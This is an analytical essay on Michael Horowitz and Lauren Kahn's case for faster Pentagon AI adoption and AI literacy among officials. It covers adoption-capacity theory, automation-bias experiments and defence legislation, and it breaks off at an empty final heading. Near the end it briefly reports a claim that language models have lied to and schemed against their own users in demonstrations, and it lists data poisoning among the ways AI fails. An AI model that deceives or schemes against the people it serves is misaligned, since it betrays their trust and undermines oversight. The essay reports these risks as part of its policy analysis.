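# The Perry World House case for faster Pentagon AI adoption and AI-literate officials

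## The authors and the theory that adoption matters more than invention

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, American scholars of military technology, have argued in two articles for policymakers that the US military has more trouble adopting artificial intelligence than inventing it. In a 2020 article for War on the Rocks, a defence commentary website, they called for officials who understand AI well enough to make decisions about it. In "A Force for the Future", written with Laura Resnick Samotin for Foreign Affairs in 2022, they called for quicker experiments and for care over safety when systems enter service. Both articles address the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War. They draw on a theory that Horowitz developed years earlier by studying battleships, aircraft carriers, atomic bombs and suicide bombers.

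Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He became director of Perry World House, the university's global policy centre, in 2020, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House director returns to Penn* (2024). In April 2022 he took leave to run the Pentagon's new Office of Emerging Capabilities Policy. The office's job was to shape policy on technologies such as AI, according to Perry World House (2022). The Foreign Affairs article he co-wrote, which criticized the Pentagon, came out in the May/June issue, just as he was starting work there. In 2023 he became the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. He returned to Penn in August 2024 and directs the centre again. He is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

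Kahn was a research fellow at Perry World House, where she helped launch its project on emerging technologies. She moved to the Council on Foreign Relations and then to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *Lauren Kahn* profile, she then went on assignment to the Pentagon office that Horowitz was the first to head. That posting has ended, and she is now a senior research analyst at CSET, according to her author page at LLRX, a web journal on law and technology. Samotin held a postdoctoral fellowship at Columbia University in 2022 and now teaches at West Point. Her doctoral subject, according to the United States Military Academy's *Laura Samotin* page, was the "nonmaterial determinants of military effectiveness", which is close to Horowitz's own subject.

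### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) asks why some new ways of fighting spread through the world's armed forces while others stay with one or two countries for decades. According to his adoption-capacity theory, an innovation's spread depends on how much money and organizational change it requires, and on whether potential adopters can manage both.

The theory covers only what Horowitz calls major military innovations. A *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies (2018), a student journal, explains his definitions. The term means "major changes in the conduct of warfare" that matter to leading militaries and aim to turn capabilities into power more efficiently. A new weapon qualifies only if it comes with a new way of using it. Each innovation also has a demonstration point, when a first mover's action shows everyone else roughly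 what the innovation can do. For the atomic bomb, that was Hiroshima. Other states then have to respond by trying to adopt the innovation, building something to counter it, allying with or against the first mover, or staying neutral.

Financial intensity is the amount of money that adoption takes. It depends mostly on the cost per unit. Civilian use lowers it, because companies then have their own reasons to build and copy the technology.

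Organizational capital is harder to pin down. Horowitz calls it "a virtual stockpile of change assets", which in practice means a military's capacity to change its doctrine, training, recruitment and promotion to use something new. He estimates it in three ways:

- **Breadth of critical task.** An organization that defines its purpose broadly should find it easier to take on something new. Horowitz reads this from internal documents. The US Marines, for instance, define their objectives more widely than the Army does.
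- **Spending on experimentation.** Budget data show how much a military puts into trying out disruptive ideas.
- **Organizational age.** Horowitz expects organizations to grow rigid as they get older. For a state's military he counts the years since the last change of regime or the last major war that the state lost.

Both kinds of demand slow an innovation's spread, but they favour different countries. High financial intensity helps rich states, since they can pay. A high demand for organizational capital gives the first mover a longer lead and tends to hurt the leading powers, whose bureaucracies have the most to reorganize. This second effect matters for the Pentagon because a country with the world's largest defence budget can still lose ground if the innovation it needs to adopt is cheap but disruptive.

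Horowitz tested the theory on four cases. The outcomes below follow Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

| Innovation | Financial intensity | Organizational capital required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Few navies adopted it; most preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, or sided with the United States |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The gap between major powers and the rest widened; falling costs later let in new adopters |
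| Battlefleets | Medium | Medium | They spread much as the theory predicts, and Germany gained on Britain |
| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; older, successful groups mostly did not |

Germany gained from the dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship, even though Britain led the world in battleships at the time. The dreadnought was so much better than its predecessors that it devalued every older fleet, and Britain had many old ships to rebuild or abandon. Germany had less to lose, and although its fleet was inferior at first, it narrowed Britain's lead.

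Aircraft carriers show the organizational side better. Horowitz (2018) retold their history with AI in mind in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at using battleships, it saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power. Even after every navy knew this, copying it was hard because crews had to launch and recover aircraft at sea and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. In 2018, after two decades of work, China was only beginning to get good at it.

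Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* supports Horowitz's reading, finding that the three navies had similar technological opportunities but differed in their institutional capacity to exploit them. But *Naval Air Operation*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reports the historian Geoffrey Till's view that strategic position explains much of Britain's lag. German air raids on London in the First World War had shown that Britain was open to attack from the Continent, and it could not spend its limited defence money on naval aviation alone. Treaty limits also encouraged all three navies to develop carriers. *Midway: Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine*, on the US Navy's history site, dates the carrier's rise as a capital ship to the Washington Treaty of 1922, which restricted battleships.

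Analysts disagree even about whether Japan belongs among the successes. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2023) argues that Japan's entrenched naval hierarchy failed to see the carrier's value relative to the battleship, and it cites the production of seven Japanese carriers and ninety American ones in 1942 and 1943. Those numbers probably reflect shipbuilding capacity at least as much as the decisions of naval leaders. The carrier case is good evidence that inventing a technology does not secure its benefits, but weaker evidence that organization, more than money or geography, decided who benefited.

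### Applying the theory to AI

Horowitz's theory covers military innovations, and by his own definition AI was not yet one in 2018. He compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, as a general-purpose technology that improves many others and has no single use. AI can drive a vehicle, pick objects out of a video feed, or help a commander coordinate an operation. A military innovation would be a new way of fighting built around such abilities. Horowitz had not yet found one, and AI in war had not even reached the stage of the tank's first appearance in the First World War.

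So he adapted the theory and asked how the technology's use might change the character of warfare, which organizations could absorb it, and how fast it would spread.

The speed of adoption depends partly on cost. The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. It would look the same if an algorithm flew it, because the difference is software, and software spreads easily. But training the algorithm can take a great deal of computing hardware, which could price out all but the richest companies and countries.

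The larger uncertainty in 2018 was where the useful military systems would come from. Horowitz described two possible futures. In the first, commercial AI supplies most of what militaries need, companies in many countries copy each other, and no lead lasts long. The advantage then goes to whoever organizes best around tools that everybody has. He pointed to the Battle of France in 1940, when the British and French also had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a better concept for using them together. In the second, the most valuable applications have no civilian counterpart, so copying is difficult and the early adopter keeps its lead. These applications might include software that runs a whole battle at machine speed, or systems that need heavy protection against hacking and spoofing.

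He did not choose between these futures. Events since then have favoured the commercial one, at least for language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that by 2026 US Central Command was using Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, in wartime operations. Commercial development makes the organizational half of the theory more important, because rivals can buy or copy much of the technology.

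Horowitz expected resistance to rise when AI threatens the jobs that carry prestige and lead to command. The US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had been hesitant about pilotless aircraft. Software for managing battles would require larger changes, including new specialities and different recruitment and promotion, so that people who understand both operations and algorithms can rise. He drew here on the political scientist Stephen Rosen, whose research shows that militaries adopt innovations when they promote officers with the new expertise.

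Project Maven began as the first activity of a Pentagon initiative called Algorithmic Warfare, with Google as a partner. It was meant to automate the analysis of drone video, a task similar to tagging personal photos. Horowitz classed Maven as a sustaining technology, one that improves what an organization already does. The Pentagon could absorb it with little trouble because it threatened no high-status career and left the services operating as before.

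The X-47B, an experimental drone, could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it autonomously, and an armed, stealthy successor might have flown into dangerous airspace. The US Navy instead funded the MQ-25, a drone that supports piloted jets such as the F-35 by refueling them in flight. Horowitz attributed this outcome to bureaucratic politics and suggested that it might be "the canary in the coal mine" if the US military later fell behind. Like the Royal Navy, the US Navy accepted the new aircraft technology but used it to support the platform it already valued.

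### Objections to the theory

Organizational capital is the weakest part of the theory. The *Book Review* complains that Horowitz never defines it outright and that he borrows the idea from business, where analysts calculate it by subtracting a firm's physical assets from its stock-market value. Measuring it as a remainder invites circular reasoning, such as concluding that a military must have had the capacity to adopt carriers because it adopted them.

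Horowitz's three measures partly solve this problem, because anyone can look up a budget or the date of a lost war before knowing who adopts what. They still require some judgement. The age of the US military, for example, depends on whether one counts Afghanistan as a major war that it lost. It is harder to establish how much organizational capital an innovation requires. Horowitz infers this from how much the first mover had, and for AI in 2018 there was no first mover to examine. That may be why the 2018 article offers questions and scenarios instead of the codings used in the book. In the article, he also concedes that arguments from organizational culture risk tautology, because it is hard to tell whether an organization can adopt a technology until it has tried.

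The *Book Review* notes that the measures also leave out how well educated the workforce is. This is odd, since Horowitz later asked for better-educated officials.

The theory also explains much less about who wants an innovation than about who is able to adopt it. The *Book Review* compares a Swedish Gotland-class submarine, which costs about $100 million and has a crew of 25, with an American F-18 fighter, which costs about $85 million and needs some 20 people to fly and maintain it. Both should rate as medium in their financial and organizational requirements, yet most states have fighters and far fewer have submarines. North Korea, with one of the world's poorest economies, got nuclear weapons because it was determined to have them.

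Horowitz had anticipated this in the book. He argued that demand may predict which states will try, but not which will succeed. Threats are also hard to observe directly, so analysts end up inferring them from adoption, which is also circular. And he claimed only that capacity is a necessary part of the explanation. His point about success is strong, since the Soviet Union wanted carriers for decades, but it helps less with cases where nobody tried. The Navy's refusal to fund an armed successor to the X-47B could mean that pilots and their allies blocked it or that the Navy judged tankers to be the better purchase, and the budget decision alone does not show which.

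The same problem arises in the most detailed dispute about the theory, which concerns suicide bombing. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), argued that the tactic costs little but forces a group to change its recruitment and training. For example, operatives no longer need to learn how to evade capture. Older organizations with settled methods should therefore struggle to adopt it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did, and the Palestine Liberation Organization held off until the Al-Aqsa Intifada. Al-Qaeda, which had little operational history of its own, sent people to learn from Hezbollah. Horowitz examined 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which used suicide attacks, and found that younger groups were more likely to adopt the tactic.

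Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, re-examined the case and concluded that it does not support the theory. They objected to age as a measure of flexibility and proposed size instead, because Clayton Christensen's work on disruptive innovation, whose vocabulary Horowitz uses, is about large firms, not old ones. They also objected that Horowitz had calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year counted as 23 years old. He had also assumed that every terrorist group had an interest in suicide attacks, so he counted every group that did not use them as unable to adopt them. When Gilli and Gilli added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, the theory's key variable lost statistical significance at the 5 per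 cent level in seven of nine models.

Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli quote and summarize his reply in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. He argued that they had misunderstood the theory, which draws on a wide management literature, especially Rebecca Henderson's research into makers of photolithographic equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips. He said they should therefore have tested whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing began in 1981, rather than its size, since groups with habits from before that date should adopt the tactic less often. He ran new tests, including one that excluded groups that had ceased to exist before 1987. He also criticized the armoured-vehicle measure, pointing out that suicide bombers mostly hit stationary targets such as police stations and that Hamas had bombed Israeli buses. The vehicle data also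 stopped in 2001, before the tactic's most prominent decade.

His criticisms of that measure of demand are fair, and Gilli and Gilli admit that it is imperfect. But the critics have the stronger argument about founding date, which is still not a good measure of flexibility. Eighteen of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have been more flexible than older groups, or they may have formed intending to use a tactic they had just seen work, and we can't tell which from the date alone.

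Gilli and Gilli win only a narrow point, though, and they acknowledge this, stressing that they do not regard organizational factors as unimportant. In a separate article, they drew on Horowitz's work and found that organizational challenges do constrain the spread of drone warfare, which is much more similar to military AI than suicide bombing is.

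## The case for teaching officials about AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it on keeping the US lead in AI. The commission, co-chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt and former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, asked for outside ideas. *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2020) addressed the commission's question about expertise and skills, and quoted Schmidt's 2018 remark that the Pentagon "does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem." Horowitz and Kahn received part of their funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's program for funding social science.

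Most discussion of AI talent at the time was about recruiting engineers. Horowitz and Kahn agreed that this was critical, but they were writing about the generals, senior civilians and congressional staff who decide which programmes to fund, what to buy and when to use it. These people are generalists and will mostly remain so. They need AI literacy, meaning enough understanding of what AI can and cannot do to make sound decisions about it without being technical experts.

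Officials who lack AI literacy, the argument goes, won't know what questions to ask. They will struggle to see which of their problems AI could help with, and they may be overconfident about what is feasible. They will then approve systems that cause more errors and accidents than necessary, and adoption will go badly. Officials will also use AI to inform their own decisions, so they need to know when to doubt it.

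The article's main example is the New York City Council, which voted unanimously in December 2017 for a task force on the algorithms that the city used. One member said of them, "I don't know how it works." Horowitz and Kahn feared that national policymakers would be "black boxed" in the same way. But the council member knew that he didn't understand the algorithms, and he asked for more oversight, which was a reasonable response. The article gives no case in which better-informed officials made fewer mistakes. The assumption that they would was plausible in 2020, and Horowitz and Kahn later tested part of it.

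### What officials should learn, and how

Horowitz and Kahn wanted officials to learn about the ways AI fails before anything else:

- Algorithms are brittle, which means that they can fail when someone uses them in conditions they were not designed for.
- An adversary can poison the data that a system learns from.
- Data sets can carry systematic biases, which the algorithm then reproduces.
- People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

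They also wanted officials to understand that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. An official who thinks of it as a part to add to an existing weapon will misjudge where it fits and how much else has to change. Officials should also know how far other countries have got with AI and how they fund, regulate and staff their programmes.

For current leaders, the Perry World House paper suggested wargames and simulations, examples of successful and failed AI projects, training about cognitive bias, a basic "coding 101", and executive courses at universities such as Stanford. Georgetown's CSET was already teaching congressional staff, and the paper called for such efforts to grow rapidly. Over the medium term, it recommended that every senior leader's staff include someone with AI expertise, and that the government select and promote policy officials who have it, much as the government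 had once brought in engineers. In the long run, it recommended better teaching of science and mathematics, starting in schools.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that hiring more experts would not be enough, because experts "won't be everywhere at once" and a growing share of ordinary decisions would require some technical understanding. An adviser can explain a system, but the leader still has to weigh it against other considerations.

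Congress had already required the secretary of defense to develop an AI education strategy for service members, in Section 256 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Horowitz and Kahn called this a first step. They questioned how well the Pentagon would carry it out, given the known weaknesses of professional military education, and noted that most policymakers are not service members.

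The article never mentions adoption-capacity theory, but it cites research showing that military innovation depends more on organizational change than on invention, and it uses a phrase from Horowitz's 2018 article about how organizational decisions "generally shape the impact of that technology". The rest of the connection is an easy inference, because the Perry World House article recommends changes to training, recruitment and promotion, and the capacity to make such changes is most of what Horowitz means by organizational capital.

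However, Horowitz's cases suggest that education has limits. The British admirals who undervalued the carrier knew about naval aviation, and the US Navy knew what the X-47B could do. If careers and budgets explain those decisions, a course on aviation would have changed little. Promoting people with the new expertise addresses that problem more directly than "coding 101" does, because it changes who makes the decisions.

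### Whether knowledge improves judgement

In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) uses these accidents to show the harm automation bias can do, and describes an experiment on who is most prone to it.

The researchers recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds with some of the aircraft's features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, participants then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this advice came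 from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

They also scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (how much the person had heard or read about AI), and experience of programming and AI applications. The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change an answer after advice from an AI.

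| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too readily, and those who know a lot are more selective.

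Because the advice was sometimes right, changing an answer could be an improvement. Better evidence comes from the participants who had done poorly in practice. Of their changes that affected whether an answer was right, about 50 per cent were improvements among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to go with better judgement, at least among people who are unsure of themselves.

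But the researchers measured AI background and did not assign it, so people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways that make them careful. High scores were also rare. Three-quarters of the scores fell below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 of 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right. The rise in reliance at the lower end is therefore based on many more people than the fall at the upper end.

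This complicates the case for the short courses that the 2020 article recommended. An official who starts with no knowledge and attends a one-day briefing may end up near the middle of the curve, where reliance on the machine is greatest. Reliance rose most steeply with familiarity, which is what a crash-course handbook or a series of talks is most likely to provide. Horowitz and Kahn's syllabus partly guards against this by including failed projects and training about automation bias. But nobody in the experiment took a course, so it cannot show whether a good one would move officials past the point of greatest reliance. Whoever runs such a course could test this by giving officials some wrong advice before and after it.

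Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. A logistics officer who knows supply routes well may be able to reject a bad recommendation without knowing how the algorithm produced it.

The closest thing to a test on soldiers is a follow-up at West Point, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages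 include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

Cadets also paid more attention to testing than the public did. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while for the public the two figures were almost the same. Horowitz and Kahn had hoped education would produce this behaviour. All West Point cadets learn to work with AI tools, and they also study warfighting and high-stakes decisions.

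It is much less clear that the AI teaching made the difference. Cadets scored higher on AI background, but in the statistical model, being at West Point significantly predicted who followed wrong advice and AI background did not. The model tested only for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the earlier study. Cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years later, when far more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause, and they want the experiment repeated with mid-career and senior officers, who are closer to the people the 2020 article was about.

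The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a combat system that had identified the aircraft correctly. They report that cadets did no better than the public, failing to follow correct advice in about 44 per cent of trials, compared with 45 per cent for the public. But these figures are probably a poor measure of distrust. The 516 cadet trials roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right and the cadet had no reason to change it.

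People may defer more readily to a chatbot than to a label on a picture of an aircraft. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes research from January 2026 at the Wharton School, which found that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results. Some rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If that happens in a headquarters, knowing about AI's flaws will not be enough, and commanders will have to build checks into their staff's work. The Patriot accidents suggest the same, because established practice there was to default towards the automated settings. Senior officers set such practices, which may be the best reason to educate them in particular.

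### What Congress and the Pentagon have done

Later in 2020, the Pentagon issued the education strategy that Section 256 required. The strategy grouped personnel by what they would do with AI, from leaders who set policy to staff who use the tools, and proposed different training for each group.

Progress since then is hard to measure. One reason is that the Pentagon cannot reliably identify its AI-capable people or the positions that need them, according to *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, a June 2026 article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The article draws partly on a December 2023 audit of the Pentagon's AI workforce by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. In March 2026 Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users' judgement sharp or even monitoring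 how the tools affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat thought the hurry to deploy the models might be the reason.

Civilian agencies, which Section 256 did not cover, have a similar problem. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on interviews with federal technologists, reports that some senior officials do not understand AI or have no time to learn about it. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and shared services for the government, runs an AI training series, but busy staff have little incentive to attend. Agency inventories, from which the Pentagon is exempt, show that contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details, so officials often have to judge a seller's claims. Brookings recommends different levels of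 training for different roles, with time set aside for it and credit in annual evaluations. These recommendations are close to what Horowitz and Kahn wanted.

The committee chairman's draft of the House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 contained two provisions that come closer to the 2020 proposal than Section 256 did. Section 833 would require the Pentagon's civilian acquisition staff, who buy its equipment and services, to stay proficient in digital and AI literacy. Section 834 would require people in critical buying jobs to demonstrate their proficiency, and completing a course or holding a certificate would not be enough. Given the experimental results, Section 834 may be the more valuable provision, because people would have to show what they can do after the training.

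ARI objects that the two sections would help the people who buy and oversee AI but not those who build it. This is not a flaw by Horowitz and Kahn's reasoning, because the buyers are the generalists who need to learn about AI. ARI's more serious objection is that the bill would let the Pentagon define AI literacy and decide how strictly to test for it. The sections would also leave out commanders, policy officials and congressional staff.

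Other measures from 2026 again focus on hiring. A presidential memorandum in June ordered a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work, and a House subcommittee proposed pilot schemes for recruiting technical staff. These could help in a crisis, but they leave knowledge of AI with specialists.

The 2027 defence bill is not yet law. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a stopgap to fund the government (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). If Congress does not finish the bill before the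 new Congress convenes on 3 January, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

Precedent suggests that Congress will pass some version of the National Defense Authorization Act. According to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025), the Senate passed the 2026 version by 77 votes to 20, and its enactment extended an unbroken run of annual acts to 65 years. The president signed it on 18 December 2025, according to The Lobby's bill tracker page, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The AI literacy sections are less secure, because negotiators can drop or weaken them at any point before the final vote.

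## The case for moving fast until a system is fielded

Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin (2022) argue in *A Force for the Future* that a US military that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind its rivals, while one that moves too fast may field systems that cause deadly accidents. They judge slowness to be the larger risk, but they don't want the Pentagon to hurry all three phases of a technology's development. They see little harm in moving quickly through invention, when people create the technology, and incubation, when they experiment with it and with ways of using it. They want the Pentagon to deal thoroughly with safety and reliability during implementation, when the technology goes into real use.

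Part of the Perry World House evidence that the Pentagon adopts technology slowly comes from the predecessors of the X-47B. In 2003 the Air Force and the Navy began joint work on the X-45 and X-47A, stealthy pilotless aircraft for surveillance and strikes. Many military leaders saw them as a threat to the F-35, and the Air Force pulled out. Loyal Wingman, a pilotless aircraft that uses AI to help groups of aircraft coordinate their attacks, did well in several experiments, but by 2022 the military still hadn't made serious use of it. A new technology took about five years on average to get from the laboratory to the battlefield in the early 1960s, and a decade or more by 2022.

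Horowitz and colleagues worry about accidents in which ordinary algorithms are used in the wrong conditions. An algorithm gives a clear verdict even when the situation calls for hesitation, and an air-defence system working outside its normal limits might launch a strike that nobody intended. The country it hit might not believe the strike was a mistake. In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly suspected that a warning of incoming missiles was false. Horowitz and colleagues also imagine the reverse, where soldiers checking an AI's advice under the same pressure might accept it even though it is wrong.

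### A maintenance tool in three phases

The Pentagon has worked for years on software that predicts when a part will fail. Kahn (2023), in *Risky Incrementalism*, describes a tool that improved the maintenance records of H-60 helicopters, and an Army contract with IBM to schedule armoured vehicle repairs using sensor data. The following case only illustrates how such a tool might pass through the three phases.

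During invention, engineers train a model on old repair records and sensor readings from helicopters. If the model is useless, they lose some time and money.

During incubation, one squadron runs the tool alongside its usual inspection schedule. Mechanics record each case where the two differ and find out which was right. Officers try new ways of ordering spare parts. A bad prediction does no damage because the mechanics still follow the usual schedule.

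Implementation begins when the squadron drops the old schedule and relies on the tool. If the tool then misses a worn gearbox, a helicopter may crash. Before implementation, testers should try the tool on missing readings, mislabelled records and, if the model was trained on helicopters at sea, data from a desert base. Horowitz and colleagues propose such tests, in which examiners deliberately feed a system complex or incorrect information. The results would give operators a margin of error, so that they know when to question the tool.

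### The recommendations and the theory

The 2022 article doesn't mention adoption-capacity theory, but it shares the theory's main ideas. The table lists Horowitz and colleagues' recommendations on the left and an inferred link to the theory for each on the right. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was then a new Pentagon office for spreading AI through the department.

| Recommendation | Inferred link to the theory |
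|---|---|
| Build a common data infrastructure, because each unit stores its data separately and in its own way | Each new project would demand less reorganization |
| Give the head of the CDAO enough authority to overcome bureaucratic barriers | Someone could change the services' habits from outside |
| Have the Research and Engineering office coordinate innovation, which is spread over at least 28 organizations | Successful experiments would reach other units more easily |
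| Use a new fund, the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, to build and try prototypes faster | Spending on experimentation is one of Horowitz's three measures of organizational capital |
| Hire more people who study AI, and give staff extra pay or time off for coding and data courses | Recruitment and training are part of organizational capital |
| Reward managers for how many experiments they run, whatever the success rate | Careers would no longer suffer from a failed attempt at something new |
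| Test systems rigorously before fielding them | None |

The theory explains who adopts an innovation but not whether the result is safe, so the case for caution depends on other evidence, such as the Patriot accidents and research showing that people defer to AI more under stress.

The proposal to reward the number of experiments responds to a real problem. Pentagon officials often delay or avoid risky projects to protect their reputations, so promising ideas disappear along with bad ones. But managers could raise their count by running trivial experiments, so someone would still have to judge whether each one taught the department anything.

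Horowitz and colleagues say almost nothing about budgeting and purchasing, a serious gap, much of which Kahn filled a year later. She describes a "valley of death" between a technology's development and its purchase by the military. The armed services often want a more mature product than the science and technology offices are willing to fund, and the Pentagon buys software even more slowly than it buys weapons. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps commercial firms sell to the military, can offer money and quicker contracts, but Kahn considers such efforts stopgaps. She cites a Government Accountability Office count of almost 700 Pentagon AI projects in fiscal 2021, but only 17 of 88 major weapons systems had AI projects clearly attached to them.

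The valley lies between the incubation and implementation phases. Faster invention and experimentation could leave the Pentagon with more prototypes that it never buys.

### Ranking the two risks

Horowitz and colleagues don't estimate how likely either danger is. They point out that China was spending roughly as much as the United States on AI research and development and integrating the results more aggressively into military strategy and planning. It was also bringing an advanced armed drone into service and using AI to wargame a conflict over Taiwan. Apart from the drone, most of this is evidence of what China wants. In his theory, Horowitz distinguishes wanting an innovation from managing to adopt it, but he and his colleagues don't examine whether China's military is any better at reorganizing itself.

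A better reason to fear slowness is that reorganization takes years, and a war may not allow that much time. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, a total war with an adversary like China would lower most, but not all, of the barriers to adoption, and by then it might be too late. The military would have to redesign its doctrine and training, and mass-producing drones would require substitutes that don't yet exist for Chinese components. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), from the US Army War College's press, similarly argues that American purchasing can't keep up with how quickly China and Russia adapt.

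Horowitz has since given a reason to be less alarmed. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* series in autumn 2025, he called the competition a marathon rather than a sprint. He said that he and Kahn expect AI companies to keep overtaking one another because the commercial incentives are so large, so a military that falls behind in adoption can catch up.

These positions are consistent if the slow part of adoption is organizational. A military can buy a better model within months, but it can't train and promote a generation of officers that quickly. The case for moving fast is therefore stronger for training, doctrine and promotion than for buying the newest model.

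The risk of accidents now looks larger than it did in 2022. Horowitz and colleagues played down fully autonomous weapons partly because even optimistic forecasts put high-level machine intelligence more than half a century away. AI has since progressed faster than those forecasts predicted. A 2026 Foreign Policy article warns that large language models fail in novel ways, can be hacked and manipulated, and have lied and schemed against their own users in demonstrations.

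Ranking the risks the same way for all military AI also seems too coarse. Slowness is probably the larger risk for spare parts and paperwork, where mistakes are mostly small and people can correct them. For a system that advises leaders on a missile warning, one error could do more harm than years of delay. Horowitz and colleagues think most nuclear powers understand the danger of giving AI control over launches, but they accept that algorithms might one day advise on them.

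### Whether experiments are harmless

Experiments with the maintenance tool are safe because nobody depends on its predictions, but not all military experiments are like this. Kahn reports that Project Maven required its developers to integrate their algorithms in 90-day sprints, and that its first models were working in combat operations by the end of its first year. She considers it a great success and credits a small team that worked closely with users. But the team was still learning what its models could do while troops were using them in a war. Incubation and implementation overlapped, so the advice to be quick in one and careful in the other doesn't settle what the team should have done.

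Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that the Pentagon selectively reveal prototypes, including failed ones, so that China wastes effort chasing flawed American systems. This might work, but China might also conclude that the United States is further ahead than it is and field its own weapons sooner, with less testing, which would raise the risk of the accidents the article warns about.

Generative AI adds a further difficulty, which *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes as an "inverted development curve". Older software took a long time to prototype, but the steps from a working prototype to a reliable product were fairly well understood. A product built on a language model gives plausible answers almost as soon as development begins, and most of the hard engineering comes afterwards. A good demonstration is therefore a poor guide to the risk of deployment.

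This supports Horowitz and colleagues' decision to put the most care into implementation, but it also makes that phase, where the Pentagon already gets stuck, longer and more expensive. The Pentagon may also have to redo some of the work for each new model, and according to War on the Rocks, its 2026 strategy requires adopting frontier models within 30 days of release.

Horowitz has more recently loosened the rule for some equipment. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he distinguished expensive systems that the military will keep for decades, such as submarines, from cheap ones that it will soon replace. He said the military can take more risk in both developing and fielding the cheap ones, because another system will be available if one fails. That is sensible if the risk is wasted money, but a cheap drone that attacks the wrong people does as much harm as an expensive one.

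### The argument after 2022

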